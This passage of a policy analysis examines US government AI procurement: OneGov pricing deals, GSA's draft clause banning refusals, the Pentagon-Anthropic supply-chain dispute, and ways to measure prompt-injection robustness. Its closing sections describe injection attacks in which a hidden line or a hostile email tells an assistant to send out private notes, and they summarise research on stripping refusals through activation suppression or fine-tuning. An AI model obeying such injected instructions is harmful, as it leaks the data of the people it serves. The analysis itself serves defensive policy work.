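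An earlier plan was closer to a condition of sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May the White House's cyber office was developing rules requiring the Pentagon to test the safety of AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Whether that plan became binding is unconfirmed.

### A comparison that would give better evidence

A convincing study would compare vendors that sell to the government with similar vendors that do not. Independent testers would attack both groups' products before and after a rule takes effect. The table illustrates this comparison with invented attack success rates.

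| Vendors | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to the government | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
| Do not sell to the government | 20% | 12% | −8 points |

New models, incidents and demand from companies would affect both groups, so the second group's improvement is an estimate of how much government vendors would have improved without the rule. Subtracting it from the government vendors' improvement of 12 percentage points gives an estimated effect of 4 points. Without the second group for comparison, the estimate would have been 12 points.

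Comparing vendors that sell to the government with those that don't works only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the rule. Government vendors may be larger and have more security staff, so researchers should match vendors by size, type of product and underlying model. They should also test several earlier versions of each product to see whether the groups were already improving at different rates. The first tests must take place before the government announces the rule, because some vendors will start preparing as soon as they hear of it. The testers should have the same budget for every product, write new attacks each time, and not know which vendors sell to the government.

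The largest developers would be poor subjects because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all had federal contracts, which leaves few comparable companies without them. Smaller vendors that build products on these models are more numerous. But if the rule led a developer to repair a model used by vendors both with and without federal contracts, both groups' products would improve and the comparison would not show the benefit. Researchers would need to track changes to the underlying models separately, and compare each vendor's government version with its commercial one to measure spillover.

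The study would also need many vendors, because thousands of attacks on one product still describe only one vendor's response. Suppose that the change in the attack success rate typically varies between vendors by 10 points (the standard deviation). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 4² = 98 vendors.

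That makes 196 vendors, each tested twice. Automated attacks could keep the cost manageable.

The choice of which rule to study also matters. The GSA clause doesn't require vendors to run attack tests, so if researchers found that it had no effect, they would learn little about rules that require them. M-24-18's red-teaming terms would have been a better subject if they had lasted longer.

The GovAI Coalition could run a better-controlled experiment. Hundreds of vendors use its FactSheet, and the coalition could add a requirement to test for prompt injection, have outsiders check the results, and choose at random which vendors must comply in the first year. Random selection would remove most of the concern that the vendors required to comply already differed from the rest. The coalition should also collect dated records of each vendor's tests and repairs, because a vendor could test more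 without fixing the problems it finds.

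## How much bargaining power buyers have and how they use it

Known US government business comes to less than 2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, so neither company needs it to survive. The government's influence goes beyond its spending, because a vendor that loses its approval can also lose other customers. In 2025 and 2026 it used this influence mostly to get low prices, politically neutral answers and fewer limits on how it could use the models, and it asked for much less on resistance to attack.

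### The government's share of revenue

OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic won one of the same size in July. Suppose both had received the full amount within a year, for a total of $400 million. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. The Pentagon's share would then be

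$0.4 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.4%.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI tools in that period, so a fairer measure of their business is what they would have paid at normal prices. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. If agencies had paid all of that to OpenAI and Anthropic in one year, the government's share would have been

($0.4 billion + $1.4 billion) ÷ $100 billion = 1.8%.

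This estimate is high for publicly known business, because the Pentagon figures are ceilings and GSA's savings cover more than a year and include other vendors. It leaves out classified contracts, as well as models that agencies use through a cloud company or a contractor's product. But those sales would have to exceed $8 billion a year to bring the share to 10%.

The share is even smaller for Google. A $200 million contract is about 0.05% of the roughly $400 billion its parent company took in during 2025. xAI had far less revenue when it won a contract of the same size, so it had more reason to care about the Pentagon's complaints.

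A buyer that provides only a small share of a vendor's revenue can still have bargaining power, because the vendor weighs the cost of meeting a condition against the value of the sale, not against its total revenue. If extra attack testing cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company would pay it to keep a $200 million contract. It would be much less willing to make its standard model refuse more harmless requests, because that could drive away the customers who bring in the other 98% of its revenue. The government can therefore probably get a large developer to provide tests, documents and separate settings more easily than it can get the developer to change the model everyone uses.

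### The one-dollar deals and what came after

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced deals for OpenAI's ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA (2025)) and Anthropic's Claude at $1 for all three branches of government (GSA (2025)). Google charged 47 cents per agency. GSA made these deals through OneGov, its programme for negotiating with vendors on behalf of the whole government. The renewals are mostly priced by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

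| Vendor | 2025 price | Terms after the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off token prices through 2028, with no minimum |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off token prices, with no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | The 2025 deal, extended twice, now to February 28, 2027 |

These terms come from *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month.

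An agency that uses $1 million of OpenAI's services a year at list prices paid $1 under the first deal and would pay $500,000 under the second. The same amount of use at Anthropic's list prices would now cost it $600,000. The government's total cost for the renewals is not yet known because it depends on how much people use the tools. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which warns that vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens.

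During the year when agencies paid only a dollar for access, withholding payment would have put little pressure on a vendor. An agency could only threaten to withhold future business, and that threat weakened as employees came to rely on the tools, as had happened with GCC High, Microsoft's government cloud service. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. Agencies were worried about their dependence on promotional prices before the renewals came due.

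The new pricing gives agencies some of that power back. Because they have no minimum spend, they can move work to a competitor without the lawsuits and formal notices that make ordinary contracts hard to end. This helps only if staff can switch models easily. An agency that has built its own software around one model would have to test and perhaps rewrite that software first.

GSA bargained over more than the discount. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI promised most-favoured pricing and data on usage and savings, and agreed to a checkpoint after one year. GSA also says the agreement includes its AI terms for protecting government data. None of the listed terms requires OpenAI to give agencies attack test results, although OpenAI already publishes some and could have supplied more with little effort. GSA could raise this at the one-year checkpoint.

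State, local and tribal governments can also buy under the OpenAI deal, so if GSA negotiated a security term, it could benefit cities that could not get it themselves.

### What cities can get from vendors

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI systems and depended entirely on vendors. The interviews were mainly about accuracy, bias and privacy, but officials who cannot find out how accurate a product is probably cannot find out how well it resists prompt injection either.

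Some vendors were helpful. One told a city where its drone technology worked poorly, and the city changed its rules to avoid using the drones there. But interviewees told many more stories of vendors that would not answer basic questions, change their contract terms or reduce a risk a city had found. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they declined to fill in a FactSheet or respond to items in a request for proposals. One struggling city couldn't reach its vendor, then found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

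Cities also found it hard to leave their vendors. Several could not switch off AI features that vendors had added to software the cities already depended on. One city did stop paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a city can replace a video-calling service more easily than its main office software.

Whether a city held vendors to its standards depended partly on the reviewing official's authority. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and the official in charge refused to buy from a vendor that said basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Giving a reviewer the power to block a purchase requires almost no resources, and it may do more for a small buyer than a longer questionnaire.

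But reviewers can block only the purchases that reach them, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal bidding process. Employees sign up for free services, accept donations or pay with a purchasing card when the price is below a set limit. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost $5, and a one-dollar tool would fall below any such limit. These limits exist because officials assume that cheap purchases carry little risk, but even a free transcription service can be risky if it records residents' private information.

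Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without renegotiating it. This can leave a city with terms that weren't written for AI, but it could also spread good terms. If one large buyer got a vendor to accept regular attack tests and a deadline for repairs, many small cities could adopt that contract without negotiating those terms themselves.

The study's interviewees were recruited through personal contacts, came disproportionately from large cities, and included no vendors. Smaller cities probably have even less leverage, because they have less money to spend and fewer people who know what to ask.

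### Influence beyond the contract

By GSA's estimate, AI vendors gave up about $1.4 billion for access to federal workers. They actually gave up less, since agencies would have bought much less at full price and serving an extra user costs a vendor less than the list price. Still, companies do not sell a product for a dollar unless they expect to gain something else. These vendors may have wanted later sales, or a reputation as a supplier governments trust, which helps when a bank or a hospital is choosing a model.

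Classified work is especially valuable to vendors because few companies have the cleared staff and approved systems it requires, so those that do face little competition. They also learn what military and intelligence users need, which can help them win the next contract.

Exclusion by a buyer can cost an AI vendor far more than the contract. After a court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its supply chain in September 2026, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The Pentagon's restriction covers work for the department, so it doesn't require contractors to drop Claude from their commercial work. If the department excluded a model for failing an attack test, many contractors would probably drop it from their commercial work too.

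Other buyers may also copy what a government asks for. The best evidence on this comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied California cities that required new city government buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard from the non-profit US Green Building Council. A project earns points for features such as saving energy or water, and needs enough points to be certified. The cities' rules did not apply to private builders.

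Simcoe and Toffel compared these cities over time with similar ones that had no such rule. In the cities with a rule, private developers adopted LEED more and more local building professionals became accredited in it. A city whose residents care about the environment might adopt a rule and attract green builders anyway, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Simcoe and Toffel still found an effect when they used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on differences between cities that should not come from local enthusiasm.

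Their explanation is that developers and suppliers were waiting for each other. An architect has little reason to learn LEED if nobody orders LEED buildings, and a developer won't order one if no local architect can design it. A city that orders a few LEED buildings gives architects a reason to learn, and private developers can then hire them.

AI security has a similar shortage, since few people can attack a language model well. More would learn if governments regularly paid for such attacks as tests, and other buyers could then hire the same testers and reuse their methods. Software should have one advantage over buildings, because a vendor can copy a repaired assistant to every customer for almost nothing, while a property developer has to pay for each green building.

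But LEED already existed, and a builder who follows it knows roughly how many points a design will earn. Buyers of AI have no equally settled standard for attack testing. Attackers also change their methods when a defence works, a problem green builders don't face. And a vendor can keep a government's improvement in a separate government version, as some cloud companies have done. The study is good evidence that purchasing rules can create expertise that others use, but weaker evidence that a hardened government model would lead to hardened models for everyone.

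### The draft ban on refusals

The March 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause shows that a buyer can also use its power to remove safeguards. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, under which the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or model provider's "discretionary policies". The draft added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

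A vendor could therefore have complied by turning off the filters around a model and changing its standing instructions, without altering the refusals the model had learned in training. The draft did not explain which policies counted as discretionary. Refusals required by law presumably did not count, but vendors choose most of their safety rules themselves.

However, the draft's seven-day notice rule treated weaker guardrails as a problem. GSA wanted vendors to keep some guardrails and remove others, but it had not written down which.

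Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the ban as "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". GSA published the draft on March 6, the day the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products.

By June, GSA had removed the ban on refusals, a change confirmed in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. Pullin and colleagues report that the second draft also narrowed the licence to the purposes defined in the contract and to features the vendor already sold commercially. It is unconfirmed whether the final clause, in force since October 19, also omits the ban. GSA seems unlikely to have restored it, since Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the agency made further changes that industry groups had asked for.

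GSA had invited public comments, and vendors and civil liberties groups had time to object. The Pentagon was negotiating directly with Anthropic and gave it three days.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion:

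- **February 24:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by February 27.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

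Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that AI could assemble scattered public data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, a use the law did not yet adequately address. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but objected that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations its product could support. Both sides had a serious point, because a commander cannot plan around a tool that may stop working during an operation, and requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak limit where Congress has not yet legislated.

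Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. In late October, Wilkinson still described the legal dispute as ongoing, and it is unconfirmed whether the court has since agreed to reconsider.

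CCIA, a trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. A vendor could reasonably conclude that insisting on its own safety terms is now a business risk.

In the dispute, the Pentagon used almost the strongest threat a buyer has and still did not get the term it wanted. Anthropic could refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. The government was also divided, and on October 27, a month after the ruling, GSA announced its new discount on Claude for civilian agencies. A purchase requirement for attack testing would meet less resistance, since no vendor objects to it on principle, but a vendor that refused would lose little business unless agencies agreed on the requirement.

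### Rules on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office followed with a memo in December 2025. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon gave its contracting staff templates for applying the order and the memo, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

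The templates help an official choose what a vendor must disclose, ask for it in the solicitation and write it into the contract. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of a particular purchase. According to the guidance, a contractor far removed from the original developer may have less information to give.

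This is a good model for a robustness requirement. An official with no expertise in AI could use a similar template to ask for attack test results and for a new test after each update. The administration took about 15 months to turn a presidential order into contract language, even though the order's central terms are harder to define than a successful prompt injection. By contrast, nobody has confirmed that the Pentagon has finished the AI security framework Congress ordered in December 2025.

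GSA showed similar priorities in its March draft. A contractor would have to pay for removing a system if the agency ended the contract because the system broke the neutrality principles, but the draft had no matching penalty for a system that failed an attack test.

### Whether a buyer can relax refusals safely

A vendor's refusal policy determines what authorised users may do with a model, which is a separate matter from whether anyone else can take it over. An intelligence analyst might need a model that will summarise a bomb-making manual but ignore a line hidden in it telling the model to email the analyst's notes to a stranger. The Pentagon seems to want both properties. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that AI companies must be careful about their models' "weaponization potential" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

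Some evidence suggests that a developer can remove a model's refusals without doing much other damage. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single pattern of internal activity behind refusals in each of the 13 open chat models they studied. When they suppressed this pattern, the models answered harmful requests and performed about as well as before on most tests of general ability.

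However, a developer that retrains a model to be more permissive in one area may make it more permissive in others. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many kinds of harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. Neither study measured prompt injection, so the effect on that is an open question.

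Removing a model's refusals takes away a second line of defence, even if the model resists injection as well as before. Suppose a hostile email gets past that resistance and tells the housing assistant to send out every tenant's case notes. A model with a policy against mass disclosure of personal data might still refuse, but one that never refuses would send them. The same applies if an attacker steals an employee's password, because the system will treat the attacker as an authorised user.

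The wording of the March draft would have made this worse. A vendor's decision to make its model ignore commands found in emails is also a discretionary policy. GSA surely did not mean to ban such protections, but a nervous contractor might have consulted its lawyers before strengthening them. A safer clause would require the system to carry out lawful requests from a logged-in user within that person's role, and forbid it from following instructions that arrive in documents, web pages or messages.

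The buyer can then check the result by running the same injection attacks on the standard and relaxed versions. If more attacks succeed against the relaxed version, the vendor has removed more than the buyer asked for. The buyer can also limit the damage by giving the relaxed version only to the people who need it and keeping it away from incoming mail and from tools that send anything out. These limits are workable because the analyst with the bomb-making manual doesn't need incoming mail or those tools, and the housing office, which needs both, has no use for a model that will explain how to build a bomb.
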